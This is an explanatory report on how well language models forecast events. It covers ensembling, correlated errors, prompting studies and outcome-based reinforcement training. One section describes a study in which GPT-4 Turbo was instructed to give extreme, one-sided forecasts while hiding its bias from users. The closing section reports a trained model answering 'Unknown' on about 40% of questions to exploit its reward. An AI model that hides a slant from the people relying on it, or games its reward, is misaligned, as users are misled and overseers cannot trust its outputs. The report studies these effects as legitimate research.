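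Newer models do better on at least the simpler tests of consistency. Yang and colleagues found that most of the models they tested correctly handled outcomes that exclude one another, such as different teams winning a title, and outcomes where one implies another. PaLM 2's probabilities for events and their opposites had added up to about 86% instead of 100%. But Prophet Arena asks for all of an event's probabilities together, which makes contradictions easier to avoid than when each question is asked separately.

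Foxes and hedgehogs can both contradict themselves. A hedgehog who derives every forecast from one theory can be consistent and wrong throughout. Tetlock's scenario exercise lowered the foxes' accuracy to the hedgehogs' level and made the foxes contradict themselves more. One version asked whether Canada would break up and split each outcome into detailed paths involving elections, referendums and economic downturns. Collins reports that the experts' probabilities for these paths added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes. A model prompted to list scenarios may make the same error.

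## Combining many forecasts into one

Averaging can make a group of hedgehogs forecast somewhat like a fox, because hedgehogs with opposite big ideas err in opposite directions. The leading bots also combine several forecasts, so a bot's final probability can look balanced even if each run of the model produced an argument for a single idea.

Suppose one forecaster thinks a government will fall because the economy is weak, and gives it a 90% chance of falling. Another thinks it will survive because the army is loyal, and gives 30%. Their average is 60%. If the government falls, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.49, or 0.25 on average, but the squared error of the 60% forecast is only 0.16. If it survives, the two forecasters average 0.45 and the 60% forecast scores 0.36. Either way the combined forecast is better by 0.09, which is the squared distance of each forecaster from the average.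 In general, for forecasts *p*ᵢ with average *m* and outcome *o*:

(*m* − *o*)² = average of (*p*ᵢ − *o*)² − average of (*p*ᵢ − *m*)²

The combined forecast therefore always does at least as well as its members do on average, and its advantage grows as they disagree more. It can still do worse than the best member, as it does here when the government falls. Averaging also leaves out the arguments behind the forecasts. A fox who heard both arguments might ask whether soldiers stay loyal when a weak economy leaves them unpaid, and forecast 85%.

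### Shared errors

Over many questions, the gain depends on whether the members make the same mistakes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents each model's error as a factor common to all the models plus noise of its own. Averaging reduces the noise but leaves the common factor untouched. If *N* forecasters each have a Brier score of *S*, their errors (*p* − *o*) average zero, and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then:

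Brier score of the average = *S* × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*)

Alur and colleagues' results for AIA Forecaster allow an estimate of *ρ* for repeated runs of one system. A single run scored 0.1182 on 498 ForecastBench questions and the plain average of ten runs scored 0.1140, so the formula gives a correlation of about 0.96. For different models, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 settled Metaculus questions. The table applies both correlations to forecasters who each score 0.20.

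| Forecasters | Correlation of errors | Average of five | Average of unlimited forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of one model | 0.96 | 0.194 | 0.192 |
| Different models | 0.77 | 0.163 | 0.154 |

Five runs of one model improve the score by about 3%, while five different models improve it by about 18%. The two correlations come from different systems and questions, so the size of the contrast is only illustrative. A few runs are enough because, under the formula, five give four fifths of the gain possible from any number of runs. Alur and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,610 forecasts about prediction markets, where the Brier score improved sharply between one run and five but only modestly between five and 15.

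### Pushing the average outwards

The average of several sound forecasts is often too cautious. Suppose five forecasters all start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%. But someone who had all five pieces and knew they were independent would multiply the odds by 7/3 five times and reach 98.6%. If all five forecasters had relied on the same article, 70% would be right.

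Statisticians therefore often push the average toward 0% or 100%, which they call extremizing. One method averages the logits of the forecasts and multiplies the result by a factor *d*:

logit(*p′*) = (*d*/*N*) Σ logit(*p*ᵢ)

With *d* = √3, this method combines forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% into 82%. On the ForecastBench questions, it gave AIA Forecaster a score of 0.1085, which was better than the plain average but slightly worse than the 0.1076 from Platt scaling with the same factor.

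*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) criticizes the factors used to push combined forecasts towards 0 or 1 as ad hoc, because they offer little insight beyond how far to push. The right amount depends on how much separate evidence the forecasters have, and Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Jose (2017) showed in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that the best combination does not always make the forecast more extreme.

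Runs of one model probably share most of their evidence. The gap between 0.1182 and 0.1140 implies that AIA Forecaster's runs were typically only about six points from their average, so averaging cannot have made the forecasts much more cautious. Most of the caution was probably already present in the single runs, although the superforecasters needed a similar correction, which had suggested that averaging was the main cause of caution in both.

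Extremizing can also do harm when the members are overconfident, because their forecasts need to be moved towards 50% instead. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities without letting them search. On 94 questions that closed after the models' training data ended, the plain average scored 0.313, worse than answering 50% every time. The median (0.343) and the average of the logits, which gives extreme forecasts more influence, were both worse than the plain average.

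### Asking a model to settle disagreements

Unlike an average, a model that reads all the forecasts and their reasons could in principle weigh the arguments as a fox would. Alur and colleagues tried three versions of such a supervisor on ten forecasts per question.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor picks the best of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor reads the ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
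| Plain average of the ten | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor searches for more evidence where the ten disagree | 0.1125 |

The first two supervisors did worse than simple arithmetic. The one that had to pick a single forecast did about as badly as a run chosen at random, and in 7.2% of cases its choice was no better than the three worst. Reading the arguments did not help the model tell which forecaster was right, perhaps because it shares the forecasters' mistakes and finds the same arguments persuasive.

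The searching supervisor lists the points where the ten forecasts disagree, such as the base rate, and searches for evidence on each. It then proposes a new forecast and rates how confident it is that the new forecast is better. The system uses the new forecast only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the average. The gain over the average is only 0.0015, so the comparison is better evidence that searching again helps than that the model is good at weighing views.

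### How many bots to combine

In Spring 2026 Metaculus compared bot teams of different sizes with its Pros, adding bots in order of rank. The best bot alone scored −4.51 per question. Teams of two to ten all scored around −2. The team of four did best, but the differences were too small to favor any one size. Scores fell beyond ten bots and levelled off at around 50 bots.

The same decline was sharper in the summer contest. According to Wilson, the ten best bots scored −0.26, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Teams of 30 or more also did worse than the top ten. If every question had been yes/no, the full team's score would mean that it typically gave the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the Pros did.

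Larger groups should do better according to the formula for *N* forecasters, but that formula assumes they are all equally accurate. For two forecasters with different Brier scores, *S*₁ and *S*₂, it becomes:

Brier score of the average = (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + 2*ρ*√(*S*₁*S*₂))/4

If two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.9, adding the weaker one helps only if its Brier score is at most about 10% worse than the stronger one's. At a correlation of 0.5, it helps even if its score is up to about 70% worse. Metaculus adds the weakest bots last, and many of them probably make the same mistakes as the strong ones, plus more of their own. A team's yes/no forecast is the median of its bots' forecasts, so a team of 274 bots ends up near a typical bot's forecast, however good the best ten are.

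### Adding models that err differently

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), which Tetlock co-wrote, was an early test of a crowd of different models. The researchers took the median of 12 models' forecasts on 31 questions from a live tournament and found no statistically significant difference between its accuracy and that of 925 human forecasters. With so few questions, they could have missed a sizable difference. Douven adds that the study did not show whether the crowd gained from the models' different errors or from something else.

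In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) asked which models a system should use if it can make only five forecasts per question. They work at Mantic, the company behind the bot ManticAI. They ran five models on 113 yes/no questions from Metaculus' contest in the second quarter of 2025, gave each model the same research, and scored all 101 possible teams. On their scale, answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

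The best team had two forecasts from a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Mantic had trained on forecasting questions, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but it was the hardest to replace. The best team without it scored 1.7 points lower, while leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1. Those two models gave such similar forecasts that either could replace the other.

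The researchers drew only three forecasts per model, so no team of five could come from a single model, and the finding that the best team was mixed is partly built into the test. They chose the best of 101 teams on the same questions used to score it, which inflates the winner's score. Mixtures also did better in a separate test that continuously varied the weight given to each model. There, combining GPT-5 with Gemini added at most 0.6 points to the better of the two, while bringing in the specially trained model added about 2.7.

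Jan Flatley-Feldman also included Grok in nostreambot because Grok's forecasts had a low correlation with the others'. The bot came 11th in the Spring contest, the highest place for an open-source bot, but one bot's rank cannot show how much Grok contributed.

Douven looked for the same effect by training a simple statistical model to weight the 15 models' forecasts. The weighted forecast scored 0.241 on the 94 questions, against 0.313 for the plain average. The weights correlated with how independent each model's errors were (0.48) but not with how accurate it was (−0.08). This is suggestive, but with only 15 models the first correlation could be due to chance. The weighted forecast was also only slightly better than answering 50%, so much of the improvement may have come from learning to discount overconfident models. Nine of the 15 models had negative weights, so a higher probability from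 any of them lowered the combined forecast.

### One hedgehog consulted many times

Combining models helps less if they all learned the same ideas. Even bots built by different people may depend on the same few models, since most developers choose one of the strongest available. Many bots also read the same news service, and systems that see the same market price will share its errors.

Spiro concludes from the correlation of 0.77 between the three models' errors that they are effectively "a single oracle with noise", and contrasts this correlation with the 0.1 to 0.3 usually found among people. But these errors are measured against outcomes, so they include luck that affects every forecaster alike. Suppose each event has a 50% chance, and two forecasters miss that figure by about ten points, independently of each other. Every outcome is 50 points away from the true probability, so their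 errors would still have a correlation of 0.96.

Spiro also reports the Metaculus crowd's Brier score, 0.084, which allows a rough correction. If no forecaster could have avoided that much error, the rest of the models' errors still have a correlation of about 0.5. Some of this correlation must come from missing news, since the models could not search and the crowd could. The models were also older and may have known some of the answers from training.

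Questions with fixed answers avoid the problem of luck. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong on a multiple-choice question. This happened more often when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and when they were individually accurate. Better models may therefore be converging on the same mistakes, although the paper acknowledges that some wrong options are closer to the truth, so any good model would be more likely to choose them. In a setting closer to forecasting, *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that models asked separately for trading signals still shared a bias.

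Spiro suggests that models inherit some shared errors from people. Human forecasts made before ChatGPT's release gave probabilities that were too high or too low on much the same topics as the models' forecasts (correlation 0.87). But this compares only five topics, and the correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. If Spiro is right, a crowd of models would repeat mistakes that human crowds make.

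The contests with Pros are evidence that the leading bots don't all reason like the same hedgehog. On the questions both groups answered in Spring, the ten Pros averaged about 22.6 points each on Metaculus' peer score, and the ten highest-placed bots averaged about 17.3. When Metaculus combined each group into a team, the gap was only 1.25 points on a similar scale. Combining must have helped the bots more than the Pros, which could not have happened if the bots all made the same errors.

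However, the errors that cancelled may not have come from different views about the world. A bot that misreads the resolution criteria or relies on an outdated article can be wildly wrong on a question that the other nine answer sensibly. Taking the median discards that forecast, which would help even if all ten bots had the same big idea.

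## What prompting changes

People can learn some of a fox's habits quickly. The Good Judgment Project gave randomly chosen volunteers a short course on base rates, averaging several estimates, and biases such as overconfidence. The course's acronym, CHAMPS KNOW, stands for comparison classes, hunting for information, adjusting forecasts, mathematical models, post-mortems, selecting the right questions, knowing the power players, norms of institutions, other perspectives and wildcards. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the course took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years of tournaments.

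A developer can put the same advice into a prompt at almost no cost.

### Thirty-eight prompts

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, tested such advice on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and each of the other 37 prompts added or changed one thing. The 100 questions came from ForecastBench and closed in December 2024, after the models' training data ended, and the models received no news.

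For each prompt, the researchers subtracted a model's squared error on a question under the control prompt from its squared error under the prompt being tested. They then used a statistical model to estimate the average difference, allowing for some questions and models being unusual. The table shows the prompts closest to the hedgehog and fox habits. A negative change means better forecasts.

| Prompt | What it asked for | Change in Brier score | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% (points) |
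|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | How many of 100 similar cases would end this way | −0.014 | 42.7% | 15.2 |
| Base Rate First | The historical frequency, then adjustments | −0.011 | 42.8% | 15.9 |
| Step-Back | One general principle to guide the reasoning | −0.011 | 45.5% | 15.1 |
| Pros & Cons | Reasons for and against | −0.009 | 44.8% | 15.2 |
| Multiple Reference Classes | Several comparison classes, weighted | −0.004 | 44.3% | 13.9 |
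| Superforecasting Persona | To act as a highly accurate superforecaster | −0.001 | 45.3% | 17.1 |
| Anti-Biasing (Overconfidence) | To be cautious of overconfidence | 0.000 | 45.8% | 13.7 |
| Control | Only a probability | – | 45.3% | 13.4 |
| Bayesian Reasoning | A prior, then an update for each piece of information | +0.030 | 47.6% | 19.9 |
| Propose-Evaluate-Select | Five candidate answers, then the most promising | +0.033 | 47.0% | 17.5 |

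The models' Brier scores averaged about 0.216, so the two base-rate prompts improved accuracy by roughly 5% to 6%. That is close to the lower end of the gain from training human forecasters. But each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.011, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice as large.

Testing 37 prompts adds to the uncertainty, because about two would pass the *p* < 0.05 threshold by chance even if none had any effect. Judging by the published test statistics, seven prompts passed, including four that helped and three that hurt. After a correction for multiple tests, only the harm from Bayesian Reasoning and Propose-Evaluate-Select remained significant.

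The published tables seem to apply this correction twice, which makes the helpful prompts look weaker than they were. Frequency-Based Reasoning has a test statistic of −2.56, which corresponds to *p* = 0.010. Correcting once for 37 tests raises that to 0.128, which the paper lists as the uncorrected value. Its corrected value is 0.774. No helpful prompt is significant after a single correction either, so the conclusion stands, but 0.128 is more compatible with a real benefit than 0.774 is.

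A simpler analysis, also planned in advance, found that Frequency-Based Reasoning, Base Rate First and Step-Back all produced statistically significant improvements after correction. It overstates the evidence because it treats the four models' answers to the same question as independent. It also shows gains from prompts that contain no advice. Asking a model to repeat the question before answering improved the Brier score by 0.011 in this analysis, compared with 0.016 for Base Rate First.

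Step-Back asks the model for one principle to guide its reasoning, which is close to asking for a hedgehog's big idea. It did as well as asking for a base rate. Asking for several comparison classes, which a fox would be expected to prefer, helped less. The differences are within the margin of error, so the study provides little evidence that fox-like instructions work better than hedgehog-like ones.

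The base-rate prompts may also have helped simply by lowering the forecasts. They lowered the average forecast by about 2.5 points, and across all 37 prompts, those that led to lower probabilities tended to score better (the average forecast correlates at about 0.66 with the change in Brier score). If 35% of the events happened, lowering every forecast by 2.5 points would improve the Brier score by about 0.0045, or 40% of the gain from Base Rate First, without any reasoning about past cases. PaLM 2's low probabilities had made its forecasting look better in a similar way.

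### Why two prompts did harm

The Bayesian prompt produced the most extreme forecasts, averaging 20 points from 50%, compared with 13 for the control. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying calculation. Double counting is another likely cause. The models had no news, so each "new" piece of information came from their own memory. A model that had already used this knowledge to choose a prior would become too confident by updating on it again. Murphy's system, which did have search results, also forecast worse with Bayes' rule than when the model revised its forecasts itself.

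Propose-Evaluate-Select makes the model write five answers and keep one, so it loses the benefit of averaging them. In AIA Forecaster, a supervisor that picked the best of ten forecasts also did worse than their plain average.

The researchers then tried 18 longer prompts on the same questions and added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Some prompts combined the most promising advice from the first study, and others came from earlier research or automatic prompt writers. None helped significantly. A prompt combining all the advice drawn from research on people improved the Brier score by 0.009. Base Rate First and an instruction to reason step by step had each improved it by 0.011 alone, but combining them gave no improvement, as one would expect if much of the original gains had been luck.

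Only one prompt, written by a superforecaster, had a significant effect, and it made the forecasts worse. Models had to give the odds of the event, write two or three related statements, and give new odds assuming each statement was true. The prompt worsened the Brier score by 0.023 and raised the average forecast to 50%. Tetlock's foxes also became less accurate when he asked them to consider alternative scenarios. But simpler scenario prompts did not make the models less accurate, so the complicated conditional odds may have been the problem.

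### Letting a program write the prompt

People wrote most of these prompts, and a program might find better ones. In June 2025 Wilson built a program that started from Metaculus' standard prompt and had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft 25 alternatives. The program tested them on 112 questions, then had Gemini alter and combine the five best. It repeated this until it had tested 100 prompts, and then ran the best on 230 other questions.

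The questions were still open, so Wilson scored each forecast *p* against the Metaculus crowd's forecast *c*:

Expected score = 100 × [*c*(1 + log₂ *p*) + (1 − *c*)(1 + log₂(1 − *p*))]

If the crowd says 80%, a forecast of 80% scores 27.8 and a forecast of 70% or 90% scores less. A forecast of 50% always scores 0. On the 230 test questions, the crowd's forecasts would have scored 38.8.

| Model | Standard prompt | First optimised prompt | Second optimised prompt |
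|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | −6.4 | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 16.3 | 18.1 |

The smallest model gained most, and DeepSeek-R1, which scored best with the standard prompt, gained nothing. GPT-4.1's new prompts also helped GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, but made DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 worse. These prompts were long and told the model to argue against and for its own forecast, which sounds like a way to teach fox-like reasoning. Wilson also found it easy to write prompts that made forecasts worse, and they did so again on the test questions.

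The score rewards a prompt for bringing the model closer to the crowd even where the crowd is wrong. A second Metaculus study, published in May 2026, reported how the optimised GPT-4.1 prompt did on questions with real outcomes. In the Fall 2025 contest, it averaged 2.76 points per question and the standard prompt averaged 4.71, on about 350 questions each, so the gain in the first study did not carry over. Prompts with "Bayesian" in their names did badly in both studies, although the samples were small.

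The evidence from Spring 2026 is more favorable to prompting. GPT-4.1 with an optimized prompt averaged 6.84 points and came seventh among Metaculus's 65 bots, just ahead of GPT-5.2 at its default setting. No GPT-4.1 bot on the standard prompt reached the top 12, but the margins of error are several points wide.

The 38-prompt study used models from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated it on the models that now lead the contests. Two results from later models are similar. Yang and colleagues tested a special reasoning prompt on models including GPT-5, and it made little difference to accuracy. In Metaculus' Spring 2026 survey, bots whose developers used scenario analysis or had the model criticize its own forecasts scored slightly lower than others, but neither correlation (−0.10 and −0.07) differs reliably from zero. Developers who had put more effort into reasoning than into research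 also tended to score lower (−0.26, *p* = 0.10).

### Personas

Some developers give the model a persona. In the 38-prompt study, telling a model that it was a highly accurate superforecaster moved its forecasts further from 50%, from 13 points away to 17, but did not change its accuracy. A longer version of the persona improved the Brier score by only 0.002.

Prompting with several personas, which might supply the many perspectives a hedgehog lacks, has not clearly improved forecasts. Another of the 38 prompts asked for a dialogue between two people who disagreed about the answer. Its Brier score was 0.009 worse than the control's, which is within the margin of error. Lu found that models forecast worse when they wrote a scene with famous forecasters than when they answered directly from the same news. Metaculus tried combining several personalities in one bot in early 2025 and again in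 an unpublished test on 30 questions, and saw little or no improvement. A prize-winning developer in the Fall 2025 contest called using several personas a mistake and said the model combining their answers was bad at being truly critical.

These tests are small, but the result is plausible. The personas all draw on the same model and the same news, so they can differ in tone while making the same errors.

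### A hedgehog made to order

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) came closest to deliberately prompting a model to reason like a hedgehog. In the study, 991 people could consult an AI assistant while forecasting six quantities for the end of December 2023, including the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea and the number of commercial flights in operation. One group's assistant, GPT-4 Turbo, had instructions to start from base rates, weigh evidence on both sides and follow Tetlock's advice to superforecasters.

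A second group used the same model with the opposite instructions. The model was told to ignore base rates and comparison classes, take an extreme position, present only evidence that supported that position, and admit no uncertainty. It also had to sound reasonable and hide its bias. These instructions cover most of the hedgehog profile. The control group used an older, weaker model that was told not to forecast.

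The researchers first asked both GPT-4 Turbo assistants for forecasts directly. The superforecasting assistant missed the true values by 4% to 55%. The biased assistant's forecasts were too high by 13% to 471% and were further off than the superforecasting assistant's on every question.

People then made their own forecasts with the assistants' help. The table gives their errors in standard deviations of the control group's errors, where lower is better. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the worst answers are.

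| Assistant | Average error | Average error without the Bitcoin question | Median error | Median error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Superforecasting | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Biased | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, the superforecasting assistant reduced the average error by 24% and the biased assistant by 28%. The difference was not significant, but it is surprising that the biased assistant did about as well.

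Much of this comes from one question, which asked for Bitcoin's network hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency. The answer was an enormous number that few people would know, and many participants apparently gave the price of a bitcoin in dollars instead. The median forecast in the biased group was five orders of magnitude higher than in the other groups, which put it much closer to the truth. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant reduced the average error by 41% and the biased one by 29%, and the difference became significant. The researchers decided to drop the question after seeing the data, so they treat this result as exploratory.

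Schoenegger and colleagues think that much of the benefit came from talking to a capable model that would discuss numbers and uncertainty, which may have made people think harder. Discussing uncertainty can't have helped the biased group, because its assistant was instructed not to express any. The medians suggest a simpler explanation. Without the Bitcoin question, the median error was 0.28 with the biased assistant and 0.15 in the control group, so the biased assistant made the typical forecast worse. Its lower average error must have come from preventing wild answers. Someone with no idea how many flights operate in a day can miss by a factor of a hundred, and even an assistant whose estimate is 46% too high prevents an error that large.

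The medians also show the danger of consulting one hedgehog. The biased assistant's forecasts were all too high, so people who trusted it would tend to err in the same direction, and combining their answers would not remove the error. But the study covers only six questions, and the median results reverse when the Bitcoin question is included. The researchers drew no firm conclusion about groups.

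### Why good advice does so little

The biased prompt greatly changed the model's forecasts, while good advice barely changed its accuracy. One reason is that the biased prompt directly demanded forecasts far from any historical trend. A model can follow that instruction without knowing anything about the question, but it can't follow an instruction to be more accurate without such knowledge.

Ordinary advice changes a model's forecasts, but the changes help on some questions about as much as they hurt on others, so their effects nearly cancel. Under Base Rate First, the changes in squared error on individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.106. For a forecast near 50%, a shift of ten points changes the squared error by about 0.1, so the prompt typically moved a forecast by about ten points. Asking the model to repeat the question had almost the same effect (0.097). The researchers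 had set the models to vary as little as possible between runs, so most of this movement came from the wording.

Missing information probably explains much of the weak result for base rates. The prompt asked for a historical frequency, but the models couldn't look one up. One question was whether a French weather station would be warmer on 15 December than on 8 December, where past temperatures would help a little more than advice about reasoning, which would not help. The trained volunteers in the Good Judgment Project could search for past data. Giving a model that data, with and without the advice, would show whether it lacks the habit of using base rates or only the data to do so.

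Prompting may also help stronger models little because they already do what the prompt asks, such as considering base rates. Wilson's results fit this, since the gains shrank as the models improved. But this can't explain why warning the 2024 models about overconfidence left their forecasts as far from 50% as before, since those models clearly had room to improve. A model can follow that warning by adding a caveat to its answer without changing its probability. Its stated reasons also may not determine its probability, in which case making them more balanced wouldn't change the forecast.

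The trained volunteers also forecast for months and saw how their forecasts scored, so they could learn which advice worked for them. A model that reads a prompt gets no such feedback and starts each question as it started the last. Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that larger gains will probably require other methods, such as better information retrieval or further training of the model.

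## Training models on outcomes

Training, unlike prompting, changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. A model can therefore learn from its own forecasting record, as the Good Judgment Project's volunteers learned from feedback. Developers already train models on mathematics and programming problems by rewarding correct answers, which a computer can check. Forecasts can similarly be checked by seeing whether the event happened.

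### The training procedure

Waiting for events to happen would make this training very slow, so developers mostly use past events that happened after the model's original training data ended. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure. A program uses news articles from before a cutoff date to write yes/no questions about what might happen next. The model in training, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, receives a question and earlier news, reasons in writing and states a probability. Another model then uses later news to determine what happened.

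The model answers each question four times, and a formula scores the probability in each answer against the outcome. Training then makes the answers that scored above the average of the four more likely, and the others less likely. The researchers repeated this over 5,120 questions. Only the final probability is scored, but the update affects every word that led to it, so reasoning that accompanies a good score becomes more common even if it is poor.

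### Honest probabilities and lucky ones

Suppose the true chance of an event is *q* and the model states *p*. If the reward is the Brier score with a minus sign, so that higher is better, the model gets −(1 − *p*)² when the event happens and −*p*² when it does not. Its average reward is:

−*q*(1 − *p*)² − (1 − *q*)*p*² = −(*p* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term depends only on the event. The term before it is zero when *p* equals *q* and negative otherwise, so forecasting the true probability gives a higher average score than any other forecast. Such a score is called a proper scoring rule.

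A single outcome can still reward the wrong answer. Suppose the evidence justifies a forecast of 70%. In one answer, the model argues from a single big idea and forecasts 95%. In another, it weighs several considerations and forecasts 70%. If the event happens, the squared-error loss is 0.0025 for the first answer and 0.09 for the second, so training makes the overconfident answer more likely, along with the argument behind it. If the event does not happen, the losses are 0.9025 and 0.49. The 95% answer has a slightly lower loss seven times out of ten and a much higher loss the other three times, so its average loss is 0.0625 higher.

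It takes about 54 such questions for the 95% answer's average deficit to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck. For an overconfident answer of 80%, it takes about 340. Developers therefore need thousands of questions, whereas they can tell immediately which answer to a mathematics problem is right.

The size of each reward matters as well as its sign. Suppose the model answers the question four times, with 95%, 70%, 70% and 60%. The table shows how each answer compares with the group's average.

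| Answer | If the event happens | If it does not | Average at a true chance of 70% | Average after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +0.083 | −0.342 | −0.044 | +0.54 |
| 70% (each) | −0.004 | +0.071 | +0.018 | +0.05 |
| 60% | −0.074 | +0.201 | +0.008 | −0.64 |

The last column shows the results under standard GRPO, a popular training algorithm that divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. This shrinks the rare large loss to about the size of the frequent small gain, so the 95% answer gets the highest average reward even though the scoring rule itself is proper.

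*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a 14-billion-parameter model. Under standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were within ten points of 0% or 100%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. For example, it gave a probability of zero to Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times in an appearance with Macron, which was unlikely but possible. When the researchers removed the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but some answers contained gibberish or mixed Chinese with English. After they added penalties for such text and more training questions, the share was 13.1%. A small change to the algorithm can therefore affect whether training makes a model overconfident, as hedgehogs tend to be.

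### Results from Lightning Rod Labs

Most of the published results come from Turtel's employer, Lightning Rod Labs, which sells forecasting models. Its first study, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger's *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), improved a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 7% to 10% with fewer than 10,000 training samples. Three later papers use the procedure described above or a close variant. One is the GRPO study. Another, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues' *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), which Tetlock co-wrote, compares five scoring rules as rewards. The third, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim's *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), trains a model to estimate whether an index of supply problems will jump in the next month. Lightning Rod Labs' *Foresight 32B beats frontier LLMs on live Polymarket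 predictions* tests the company's Foresight-32B, a trained version of Qwen3-32B.

The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Study | Test | Before training | After training | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* | Backtest, 1,265 Polymarket questions | 0.215 | 0.190 | Market price: 0.151 |
| *Future-as-Label* | Backtest, 293 Metaculus questions | 0.247 | 0.179 | Larger Qwen3-235B, prompted: 0.211 |
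| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* | Backtest, 965 news questions | 0.186 | 0.165 | Always 27%: 0.204 |
| *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions* | Backtest, 452 questions | 0.143 | 0.079 | Always 15%: 0.095 |
| Lightning Rod Labs | Live, Polymarket | 0.253 | 0.199 | Market price: 0.170 |

Training helped every time, and much more than the best prompts did. The gain in *Future-as-Label* is also larger than averaging could provide, since the median of seven untrained forecasts scored 0.239. But two of the untrained models scored about as badly as always answering 50% would, so they had a lot of room to improve. The trained models still did worse than the market wherever the two were compared.

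The backtests are also unreliable if the model had access to later news. The company took precautions against this, such as testing only on questions asked after the training period. Its live test avoids that risk, but the company ran it itself. More independent evidence comes from ForecastBench, a leaderboard run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which has no stake in the company. Lightning Rod Labs (2026) reports that a later model, Foresight-v3, ranked fourth there in July with 67.7 points, compared with 69.3 for the superforecasters. This result shows that a small trained model can compete live, but not how much the training contributed, because entrants may use any harness and can see market prices.

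A much smaller live test went the other way. In *Scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for AI forecasting*, a developer compares a trained model with a baseline on 35 tournament questions. The trained model did worse on the 26 yes/no questions, averaging −0.7 points against the baseline's 2.4 and beating it on only seven. It did better on the nine numeric questions, averaging 14.6 points against 9.3. With so few questions, both differences could be luck.

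### Mantic's experiment

Mantic describes how it trained its version of gpt-oss-120b in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), a guest post for Thinking Machines, which sells the training service Mantic used. It trained the model on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before this date?", with the Brier score as the reward. On Metaculus' questions from the second quarter of 2025, which Mantic also used to compare mixed teams, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on the same 100-point scale. That is roughly equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 65% to 69%. The trained model finished slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and the other leading models in the test.

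Part of this skill came from Mantic's harness. Before the training, the company's research agents collected material on each question. The model then described several scenarios, each with a weight and a probability distribution over the event's date, and the software averaged them by weight. For example, if one scenario has a weight of 20% and a 90% chance of the event before the deadline, and another has a weight of 80% and a 5% chance, the forecast is 22%. This format makes any model combine scenarios as a fox would. Without the research and the format, training raised the score by only three points, and the model never reached the score of the untrained model that had both.

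The training questions are a problem for this backtest because they ran from August 2024 to December 2025, covering the test period and the months after it. The model could have learned facts about the spring of 2025 from material on later questions, and Mantic describes no step to prevent this. Such leakage would also help explain why the model's forecasts differed from those of the other leading models, a difference that made it so useful in the company's mixed teams.

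### Questions with more than two answers

Another weakness of yes/no questions as a source of rewards is that a model with worthless reasons still gets about half of them right. Bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer on an open-ended question, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model mostly on such questions in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*.

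The researchers used programs to write about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles and filter them down to 52,183. More than 40% of the questions that passed the earlier filters contained their own answer, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting.

The model, OpenForecaster, has 8 billion parameters. It gives one answer and the probability *q* that this answer is right. Its reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and −*q*² if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance *c* of being right and the model reports *q* = *c*, the reward averages *c*². When the model's best guess has a 10% chance, that average is only 0.01, barely more than the zero it would get for answering "Unknown" with a probability of 0%. With this reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" on about 40% of questions.

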